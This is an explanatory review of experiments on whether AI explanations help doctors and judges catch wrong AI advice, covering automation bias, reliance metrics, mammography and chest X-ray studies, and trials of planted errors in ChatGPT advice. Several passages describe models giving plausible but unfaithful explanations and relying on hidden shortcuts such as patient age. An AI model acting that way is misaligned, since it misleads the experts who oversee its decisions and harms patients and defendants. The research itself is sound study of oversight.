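# AI explanations in clinical and judicial decisions: when they help experts catch errors and when they add false assurance

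## What an explanation shows and how error-catching is measured

Hospitals and courts increasingly use AI systems that recommend a decision but leave the final choice to a doctor or a judge. Many of these systems also show an explanation, which here means anything presented as a reason for the recommendation, such as a coloured patch on an X-ray, a paragraph of reasoning, a cited guideline or a list of risk factors. The usual argument for explanations is that every system is sometimes wrong, and a reason gives the person who has to catch the error something to check. But a reason also makes advice more convincing, and it may do so even when the advice is wrong.

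Many experiments have tested whether explanations help clinicians catch errors or give them false assurance. Experiments with judges have mostly tested risk scores, which provide much less reasoning than an explanation does, so applying the clinical findings to judges requires further argument.

An emergency physician reading a chest X-ray for signs of COVID-19 may have an AI system that gives its own prediction and a heatmap, a colour overlay marking the regions of the image that most affected the model's output. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), describes a study in which 45 physicians had such a system during routine work in their department. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

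The judicial case comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a first hearing after an arrest chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in which the judge received the Public Safety Assessment in a random subset of hearings. This risk assessment instrument estimates the chance of missed court dates, rearrest or reoffending. The judge saw a six-level score for failure to appear, another for new criminal activity, a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime, and an overall recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. The scores are the reason given for the recommendation.

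AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, says clinicians are moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output. It adds that this arrangement depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Heatmaps are the most common type of explanation in the medical imaging literature. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues collected, 37 used heatmaps or related methods that score parts of the input by importance. Eleven used examples, either similar past cases or counterfactuals (minimally altered images that would have flipped the prediction). Six used clinical concepts such as anatomical landmarks, and a few used if-then rules. Language models have added chain-of-thought explanations, in which the model writes step-by-step reasoning to support its answer, and cited sources.

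An explanation in any format can be convincing without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces the reader and faithful if it reports what actually drove the model's output. In one of their examples, a system has an extra component that writes explanations and was trained on explanations written by people. Its explanations will sound like a person's reasons, but nothing ensures that they reflect the computation that produced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case because it has legal consequences.

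Asking a doctor whether a heatmap looks sensible measures only plausibility. Tests of faithfulness change the input or the model. One common test erases the region the heatmap marks as important and checks whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the region probably did not affect the output much. Another test, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits to Adebayo and colleagues (2018), replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. If the explanation stays the same, the method explains nothing about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere because explanations simplify, so they would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given task than whether it is faithful at all.

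*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggested that training language models on human ratings may reward explanations that people like over explanations that describe the model accurately. It also noted that researchers had no agreed way to score faithfulness. The paper argued from incentives and did not measure how often a given model's explanations mislead.

An unfaithful explanation can still help experts catch errors. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. The highlighting has no connection with how the model decided, but users would still do better with it because they would distrust answers with highlighted punctuation.

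An explanation can also be faithful without showing whether the advice is right, and the Public Safety Assessment is close to an example. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that its scores use nine factors, with weights that appear to come from a standard regression, rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. A printout of the factors and their points would be an almost perfectly faithful explanation, but the judge could not tell from it whether this arrestee will come back to court. An explanation produces false assurance when it increases confidence in advice without making the advice more likely to be right. Both faithful and unfaithful explanations can do this.

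### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. AHRQ associates it particularly with time pressure and heavy workload. It also notes the irony that hospitals often buy AI tools to reduce workload, yet clinicians get that benefit partly by reviewing less carefully.

Complacency is a failure of monitoring. After a system has been right for months, its users pay less attention and miss the rare error. A complacent radiologist, for example, no longer opens the scans that the software has cleared. It is automation bias if the radiologist opens the scan, sees a normal breast and still reports a lesion because the software flagged one. An explanation can only help someone who is still looking at the screen, so complacency limits its use. Complacency has little time to develop in an experiment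 with a few dozen cases and far more frequent errors than in practice, so most laboratory results are about automation bias.

### Two measures of reliance

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. It is hard to measure because an expert who agrees with a wrong recommendation may already have held the same view. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore record each person's answer before and after the advice appears. They base their two measures only on cases where the first answer differs from the advice, because when the two match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

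Relative AI reliance = cases where the expert was first wrong, the AI was right and the expert switched to the AI's answer ÷ all cases where the expert was first wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the expert was first right, the AI was wrong and the expert kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the expert was first right and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 1, and neither is very informative alone. An expert who never changes an answer scores 1 on relative self-reliance but 0 on relative AI reliance.

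In an invented example of 100 cases, the expert and the AI are both right in 60 and both wrong in 10. Only the AI is right in 20, and only the expert in 10. Experts never change their answer when the AI agrees with them. Interface A produces a relative AI reliance of 60% and a relative self-reliance of 80%. Interface B, perhaps one with more persuasive explanations, produces 90% and 30%.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
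|---|---|---|
| Right answers where both were right (60 cases) | 60 | 60 |
| Right answers where only the AI was right (20 cases) | 12 | 18 |
| Right answers where only the expert was right (10 cases) | 8 | 3 |
| Right answers where both were wrong (10 cases) | 0 | 0 |
| All right final answers | 80 | 81 |
| Wrong advice accepted over a right first answer | 2 | 7 |

Average accuracy rises by one case, but the number of times an expert gives up a right answer for a wrong one rises from 2 to 7. If the ten cases are cancers the AI missed and the twenty are false alarms it would have prevented, few hospitals would want this change.

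The one-case advantage also depends on the mix of cases. B leads only if the ratio of cases that only the AI gets right to cases that only the expert gets right is above five to three. With 18 and 12 such cases instead of 20 and 10, A leads by 0.6 of a case. Experimenters usually choose this mix themselves. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate, then picked test items so that half its advice was wrong. This is a sensible way to collect enough errors, but it makes average accuracy in the experiment a poor guide to accuracy in use.

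Even a careful summary measure can miss the damage. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. In the invented example, the expert alone gets 70 cases right and the AI alone gets 80, so interface B passes with 81 and interface A fails with 80. They allow that other tasks may need other standards, and medicine seems an obvious candidate.

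The trade-off is not only a product of invented numbers. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation at all. The estimates are loose: the fall in self-reliance could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%. Schemmer and colleagues got a kinder result in their own experiment, in which 199 lay participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance slipped from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance. So people accepted more good advice, and the experiment gave no sign that they had become better at refusing bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports much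 the same pattern for written explanations. Appropriate reliance overall rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, while participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, again no detectable change. (An override is a final decision that departs from the AI's recommendation.)

Researchers have not settled on these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and another ten used an older one that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even when the person was already wrong. Under the older approach, Interface A produces 12 instances of overreliance in 20 pieces of wrong advice and Interface B produces 17, compared with 2 and 7 in 10 for the same behaviour under Schemmer's. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices,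 which seriously limits what they can show about doctors or judges.

Questionnaires about trust can't replace measuring how often people follow a system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on the system accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

Recording a first answer before seeing the AI's advice changes the task, since a lot of clinical software shows the advice immediately. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a preprint review of 45 studies by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), mentions one experiment in which clinicians performed better when the advice came before their own assessment. A figure for relative self-reliance therefore describes experts who have already committed to an answer, and they may be harder to mislead than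 experts who see the AI's answer first.

### Vignettes, field studies and the missing answer in court

Most of the evidence on clinicians comes from vignette studies, experiments in which experts decide written or pictured cases outside real practice. These studies are well suited to measuring relative self-reliance because the experimenter knows the right answer and can plant wrong advice, as researchers have done with mammograms. But participants don't have patients waiting or colleagues interrupting them, and they know that someone is observing how they respond to the AI.

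Field studies test the system in real work, so they can show whether anybody acts on it. In the emergency department study, the heatmap changed no diagnoses, so it neither caught errors nor caused them. Field studies seldom include enough wrong recommendations to measure error-catching, because an accurate model makes few errors and an ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers plant more among real patients. Ud Din and colleagues found that only four of 51 studies involved real or nearly real patient encounters. The emergency department study was one of these, but another reported better diagnosis across three centres.

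Errors are harder to measure in courts, because records show when a released defendant misses a hearing but not when a detained defendant would have appeared. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that a defendant in jail will in practice always appear in court, so nobody learns what would have happened after release. This is called the selective labels problem. Statistical methods can fill in the missing outcomes, but all of them depend on assumptions that nobody can verify. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem is common well beyond criminal justice. A version of it occurs in medicine whenever the doctor and the software agree to skip a biopsy.

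Randomising the advice solves part of this problem. In the Dane County trial, judges received the scores at randomly chosen hearings, and the analysis assumes that arrestees did not know whether the judge had seen the scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that researchers can use such a design to estimate the difference in error rates between decisions with and without the advice, although they cannot know either error rate by itself. Suppose that in each of two equal-sized groups, G people would behave well on a signature bond. Nobody knows G, but randomisation makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance variation. The number of people who got cash bail needlessly is G minus the number who got a signature bond and behaved well, which the court can count. Subtracting one group's total from the other's cancels G and gives the difference in needless cash bail. Signature bonds that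 ended badly are on record in both groups, so adding the difference in those gives the difference in total errors.

A bail trial can show whether scores make decisions better or worse on average, but not how often the judge rejected a bad score. When a judge imposes cash bail, nobody finds out whether a signature bond would have been enough for that arrestee. If the judge saw the scores at the start of the hearing, nobody knows what the judge would have decided without them either. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance cannot be calculated without both facts.

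Vignettes only partly solve this problem. Researchers can build them from the files of people who were released, whose later behaviour is known, but a judge had already considered those people safe enough to release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that experiments simplify the information a real judge has. An expression of remorse or a gang tattoo may inform a judge's prediction without being available to the algorithm, and a defendant's demeanour may sway the judge even though it predicts little.

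They also point out that judges weigh aims other than prediction, such as deterrence and retribution. A judge who overrides an accurate score has therefore not necessarily made a mistake. Risk is easier to check than other parts of the law because a missed court date is an observable event. There is no comparable benchmark for whether a legal opinion is correct or an award of damages is appropriate.

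### How rarely imaging studies have tested safety

Few studies of medical imaging have checked what explanations do when the AI is wrong, even though imaging questions usually have a right answer. Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. The results look encouraging on most outcomes. Among studies that measured each outcome directly, 25 of 33 reported that clinicians understood the explanations, 24 of 33 reported more trust, and 23 of 34 reported better diagnostic decisions.

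Only 11 of the 51 studies considered safety, which the review defines as whether explanations reduce uncritical acceptance of wrong predictions. Six were designed to test it, for instance by including cases that the AI had misclassified. Two of the six gave positive results, two negative, one null and one mixed.

Both positive results came from unusual interfaces. One, tested with 16 clinicians, deliberately slowed readers down with similar past cases, and the other, tested with 10, showed evidence for a diagnosis beside evidence against it. Among the negative results, a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians found that diagnostic accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed, and a study with ten found 86% compliance with the AI. Coloured overlays made no difference to 16 orthopaedists. In the study with mixed results, six clinicians became more confident in both correct and incorrect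 predictions.

A two-to-two split is little to go on, and the six studies did not measure the same thing. For the slowed interface, the review's main figure is a rise in overall accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%, but five extra errors did not show up in that kind of figure in the invented example. The review also describes the 86% in two ways, once as compliance on deliberately misclassified cases and once as compliance with the AI's predictions across all explanation formats. Only the first would measure overreliance.

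None of the six studies would have qualified for the review by Jackson and colleagues, which required at least 30 decision-makers per study and covered more than imaging. The larger studies in that review are also inconclusive. Thirteen of the 45 analysed correct and incorrect AI advice separately. A partly overlapping set of 13 measured how explanations affected performance. Five of these found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, clinicians accepted the AI's wrong recommendations more often when those recommendations came with an explanation.

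## Wrong advice without an explanation: mammograms and a language-model trial

We can tell whether an explanation makes experts more likely to accept wrong advice only if we know how often they accept it without one. For radiology, the clearest estimate comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 are benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from a simulated tool that the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

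| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Average correct out of 12 wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

The three groups were within three percentage points of each other when the suggestion was right, but almost 26 points separated the least and most experienced when it was wrong. A hospital that checked its radiologists only on cases the software got right would see hardly any benefit from experience.

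*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains that the first ten suggestions served to make the tool credible. Suppose a radiologist starts with no opinion about the tool's accuracy and recognises all ten suggestions as right. A standard estimate, which adds one to the successes and two to the trials, puts the chance that the next suggestion is right at 11/12, or about 92%. A radiologist who expects to be right about 80% of the time then has good reason to defer to the tool. But only 70% of the next 40 suggestions were right. Some of what looks like carelessness may therefore have been a reasonable inference from a misleading sample. All 27 radiologists saw the same opening run, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect that run caused.

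The fall of about 60 points among inexperienced readers is the difference between their accuracy on mammograms with right suggestions and on those with wrong ones. The radiologists rated no mammograms without a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to wrong advice. Suppose, for illustration, that the inexperienced readers would have got 60% right alone. Right advice would then account for 20 points of the gap and wrong advice for 40. Relative self-reliance can't be calculated either, because the readers gave no answer before seeing the suggestion. Some of the errors may have been harmless, since a rating of 2 instead of 1 is still benign.

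The suggestions came with some explanation. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, reproduces the interface, which included a heatmap that could be turned off. The experiment varied whether the suggestion was right but did not test the heatmap, so its results are a baseline for advice with an untested explanation rather than for advice with none.

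### When errors are rarer than three in ten

Sánchez argues that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. The readings had no consequences for patients, and systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. It is hard to say whether the high error rate made the effect larger or smaller. Frequent errors may have made some readers suspicious, in which case radiologists would be more likely to follow wrong advice from a more reliable tool. But radiologists may also check more carefully when their reading affects a patient's care.

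A lower error rate would make the problem harder to detect from overall accuracy. Using the inexperienced group's figures, overall accuracy is about 62% when 30% of suggestions are wrong. If 2.3% were wrong and readers behaved the same way, accuracy would be about 78%, even though four out of five wrong suggestions would still lead to a wrong rating.

The 2.3% comes from a trial of a real model in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where pathologists made diagnoses with and without the model's help. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Accuracy fell after AI help in 32 readings, and 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

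Wrong predictions harmed 12 of the 5,264 readings, but only 120 readings had a wrong prediction, so the harm rate among those was 10%. If the unaided reading counts as the first answer, relative self-reliance was at most 90%. It would be 80% if the pathologists had been right unaided in only 60 of the 120, since they would then have lost 12 of 60 correct readings. Even 80% would be much better than the mammography results. However, real errors differ from planted ones, and the pathologists may well have been unsure about the same slides as the model, which would leave fewer correct unaided readings for a wrong prediction to overturn.

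MASAI, a Swedish trial in real breast screening, randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. If radiologists had been dismissing many cancers because the AI missed them, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. These are net figures, so AI-supported reading may have missed some cancers that two unaided radiologists would have caught, while finding a larger number that only the AI pointed out. MASAI is good evidence that AI-supported screening works in that programme, but we can't tell from it how often radiologists accepted wrong advice.

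### What experience protected against

Unlike the mammography experiment, two smaller studies compared each reader's work with and without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless variation in the arteries as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

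The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were misled far more often. The kind of advice may explain some of the difference. A mark on an artery points to one place, and someone who has seen many harmless variants can look there and reject it. A bare BI-RADS category doesn't point to a place, so checking it means rating the whole mammogram again. This explanation is a guess, though, and 30 readings are too few to rule out a moderate effect on the very experienced group.

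Experience may offer less protection when the AI misses a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. According to AuntMinnie's news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers also fixated less often and for less time in these cases. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

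Missed cancers are particularly hard for an explanation to expose. If the AI has marked nothing, the person reading the mammogram has no suspicious region to examine and no claim to dispute, so an explanation that appears only with positive findings can't help.

Wrong advice can mislead physicians whatever its source. Sánchez cites an experiment in which some physicians were told that incorrect advice came from an AI system, and others were told that the same advice came from a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. If the problem is how people take advice in general, knowing the images well probably matters more than knowing about AI.

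Advice can also change an expert's confidence without changing the answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. They changed the category for various reasons, sometimes because the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. If a resident becomes more confident in a wrong rating, accuracy figures will not change.

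Routine AI use might weaken the skills that help protect experienced clinicians from wrong advice. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% before their centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

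### Trained physicians and altered ChatGPT advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

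Consulting the model was optional. About 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary for practising doctors.

According to the trial registration reproduced in Syfrah (2025), the advice consisted of differential diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o, which are lists of conditions that might explain the patient's symptoms. The researchers intended the errors to be subtle but clinically significant, and recognisable to a trained doctor. The registration does not specify whether the lists included reasons for each diagnosis. Language models often include reasons unprompted, so the trial may have tested advice with explanations attached. Because it did not vary the explanations, it can't show whether they made the errors more convincing.

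Three graders, who did not know which advice a physician had received, scored the answers. The group with unmodified advice averaged 84.9% and the group with altered advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the single most likely diagnosis were 90.5% with unmodified advice and 76.1% with altered advice.

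The main score depends heavily on that single diagnosis. The rubric in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, another copy of the registration, gives 18 points for the best top diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable one, and 1 for each plausible diagnosis, correct supporting or opposing finding, and appropriate next step. A physician who lists three diagnoses, one finding for and one against each, and three next steps can earn at most 30 points, 60% of them from the top diagnosis. An earlier plan, in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis 2 points and the other items up to 2 each, so the top diagnosis would have provided about 9% of the total for the same list. The 14-point fall therefore mostly reflects wrong final diagnoses rather than a decline in reasoning across the board.

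The average also understates how much the errors lowered performance in the cases that contained them, because the physicians with altered advice still had sound advice on three cases. If the errors did no harm there, they lowered performance on the other three by about 28 points. The drop would be larger among physicians who opened the recommendations.

But the comparison group had good advice, so the trial has the same gap as the mammography experiment. An earlier trial by Qazi's team indicates how much good advice can help. LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, reports that 58 trained physicians took part and that those with GPT-4o averaged 71%, compared with 43% for those with conventional online resources. That difference is also 28 points, probably by coincidence, since the two trials used different participants and may have used different cases. Still, physicians with altered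 advice could have scored about as well as they would have with no AI. The later trial shows that bad advice is much worse than good advice, which matters to any hospital choosing a model, but it does not show that bad advice is worse than none.

### What training protected against

Despite twenty hours of training, these physicians were still susceptible to errors that a trained doctor was supposed to recognise. Whether the training made them more resistant is unknown because, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. The earlier trial has the same limitation because both its groups were trained. Its result is consistent with trained physicians being able to use good advice well, but it doesn't show that they can reject bad advice, which is a separate skill.

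General training may help less with refusing bad advice, because knowing that language models make mistakes doesn't show a physician which of six recommendations contains one. A physician who responds to the training by trusting every recommendation a little less will reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

In the Lahore group's next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice included clinical reasoning, not just a list of conditions, and in three cases the researchers planted errors in that reasoning. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence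 interval 1.4 to 13.9), so training alone had evidently left room for improvement. The colours may have helped by directing attention to doubtful cases, or simply by passing on a second opinion from models that had detected the errors.

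## Heatmaps on chest X-rays, including those of a deliberately biased model

The mammography experiment displayed a heatmap but did not test it. Researchers have tested heatmaps on chest X-rays, including some from a model they deliberately built to diagnose pneumonia for a bad reason.

### How Grad-CAM produces a heatmap

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, a widely used method for making heatmaps, in 2017. It works on convolutional neural networks, image models that learn to detect visual patterns such as edges, textures and larger shapes. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used it on a chest X-ray model whose last pattern-detecting layer divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell holds 1,024 numbers, one for the strength of each learned pattern there.

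To make a heatmap for pneumonia, the software takes four steps:

1. It runs the X-ray through the network to get a pneumonia score, and stores the pattern strengths for all 49 cells.
2. For each pattern, it calculates how much the score would change if the pattern became slightly stronger in a given cell, and averages the results over all the cells. This average is the pattern's weight.
3. In each cell, it multiplies the strength of every pattern by its weight and adds up the 1,024 products. If the total is negative, it becomes zero.
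4. It stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray, smooths it and adds colours.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are:

Weight of a pattern = average over the 49 cells of ∂(pneumonia score) ÷ ∂(strength of the pattern in the cell)

Heat in a cell = the larger of 0 and the sum over all patterns of (weight × strength in the cell)

Suppose a cloudy texture has a weight of 0.5 and a sharp lung border has a weight of −0.3. A cell with the texture at strength 4 and the border at strength 2 scores 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. A cell with only the border, at the same strength, scores −0.6, which the heatmap shows as zero. Evidence against pneumonia therefore looks the same on the heatmap as an area that made no difference.

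The sum in step 3 also discards information about which patterns contributed to each cell. A hot cell over the lower lung means that the pneumonia score was sensitive to something there, but this could be a cloudy patch, the edge of a rib or an electrode lead. Even if it was a cloudy patch, the heatmap doesn't show whether pneumonia caused it. Shadows at the bases of both lungs can come from pneumonia or from atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and a reasonable heatmap for either diagnosis would cover the same place.

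The grid is also coarse, with each cell a seventh of the image's width. The stretching in step 4 creates the smooth colour gradients, which make a heatmap look more precise than it is.

### A pneumonia predictor trained on age

An image model learns whatever separates the diagnoses in its training data, including shortcuts a doctor wouldn't use. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) studied these shortcuts with X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. From a single X-ray, the models could identify a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.96 and age with an AUROC above 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with some attribute than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing.

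The team then trained a model to detect heart failure on data in which heart failure usually coincided with being over 63. On test patients for whom that link did not hold, its AUROC was only 0.66. The AUROC rose to 0.84 when the team first trained the network to detect pneumonia, using data without the skew, and then retrained only its last layer to detect heart failure. *Mask of Truth* adds that shortcuts make imaging models look better than they are until someone tests them on data from elsewhere.

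In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised vignette study in *JAMA* using a model that relied on an extreme shortcut. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they trained the model to predict age and presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia predictor. It rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted the collarbones, other chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of old age. In one case, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia even though the patient did not have it and the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs.

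These heatmaps appear to have been faithful, since it makes sense for an age model to rely on bone density. The study therefore tested whether clinicians could use a faithful explanation that revealed a bad model.

The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The researchers randomised 226 of them to see heatmaps with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*. The two groups add up to 457, but AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives a total of 572.

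Each clinician read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and the X-ray. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways). The first two vignettes had no AI, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports that three of the other six used a standard model and three used a biased one.

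| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model, no heatmap | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The baseline allows a comparison with no AI that the mammography and ChatGPT experiments did not. Clinicians did worse with biased advice than with no AI, assuming the two opening vignettes were about as hard as the later ones. Without heatmaps, most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly cleared. The added errors were therefore mainly diagnoses of diseases that patients didn't have.

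Accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps for both kinds of model, by 1.5 points for the standard model and 2.3 for the biased one (the table's rounded figures give 2.2). The study is evidence that heatmaps are a poor safeguard against a biased model, but it doesn't show that they increase overreliance.

### Why the heatmaps did not restore accuracy

Jabbour told MDedge that the team had expected participants to notice the problem, because the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the condition.

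Perhaps a heatmap on bones carries too little information. A clinician has to notice the bones, infer that the model used something other than the lungs, and then disregard its score. The heatmap has no label for age. By contrast, *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. Once someone has named that factor, any doctor can see why the predictions might fail in a hospital with different religious habits. According to Healthcare Dive, Jabbour and colleagues suggested that text might work better than heatmaps.

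Lack of training could also explain the result, since 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased according to patient demographics, and only 31.6% had used a clinical decision support tool before. Someone who has never heard of shortcuts might take a heatmap on the spine for a quirk of the display. But the experiment did not compare trained with untrained clinicians, so we can't tell whether the format or the lack of training was at fault.

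It is also possible that the heatmaps helped a little and the study was too small to detect it. Each clinician made at most nine judgements with a biased model, which gives about 2,000 judgements in each group. If these were all independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.3-point benefit would run from just below zero to a little over five points. The real interval is probably wider, because some clinicians are better than others, so answers from the same clinician tend to be right or wrong together. A study would need about 6,900 independent judgements in each group, more than three times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 2.3 points.

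Sample size can't be the whole explanation, however. Heatmaps would have had to add 11 points to cancel the harm, and a study of this size would almost certainly have detected a gain that large. Heatmaps probably recovered between none and roughly half of the lost accuracy.

A brain MRI experiment in the review by Ud Din and colleagues also suggests that heatmaps have a small benefit at most. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 scans without AI, then with AI predictions, then with a heatmap added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant. If the predictions already account for most of the gain, a heatmap can add little except on cases where the AI is wrong, which the reported figures don't separate out.

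The Michigan team later tried hiding wrong predictions instead of explaining them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians vignettes of respiratory failure without heatmaps. On the difficult judgements the study focused on, treatment accuracy was 62% without AI (95% confidence interval 47 to 75) and 50% with wrong predictions (36 to 65). The intervals overlap, but the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) because the analysis accounted for differences between clinicians and between patients. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in the *JAMA* study, which measured diagnoses rather than treatments.

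For some clinicians, the software replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model deferred to them. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they had without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in practice. The test also favored deferral, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, which no hospital could do.

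The model in the 2025 study also used laboratory results, vital signs and demographics. A heatmap would have covered only the X-ray, so a clinician could have seen a well-placed patch on the lungs even if an abnormal blood test had determined the score.

### Faster agreement with a marked region

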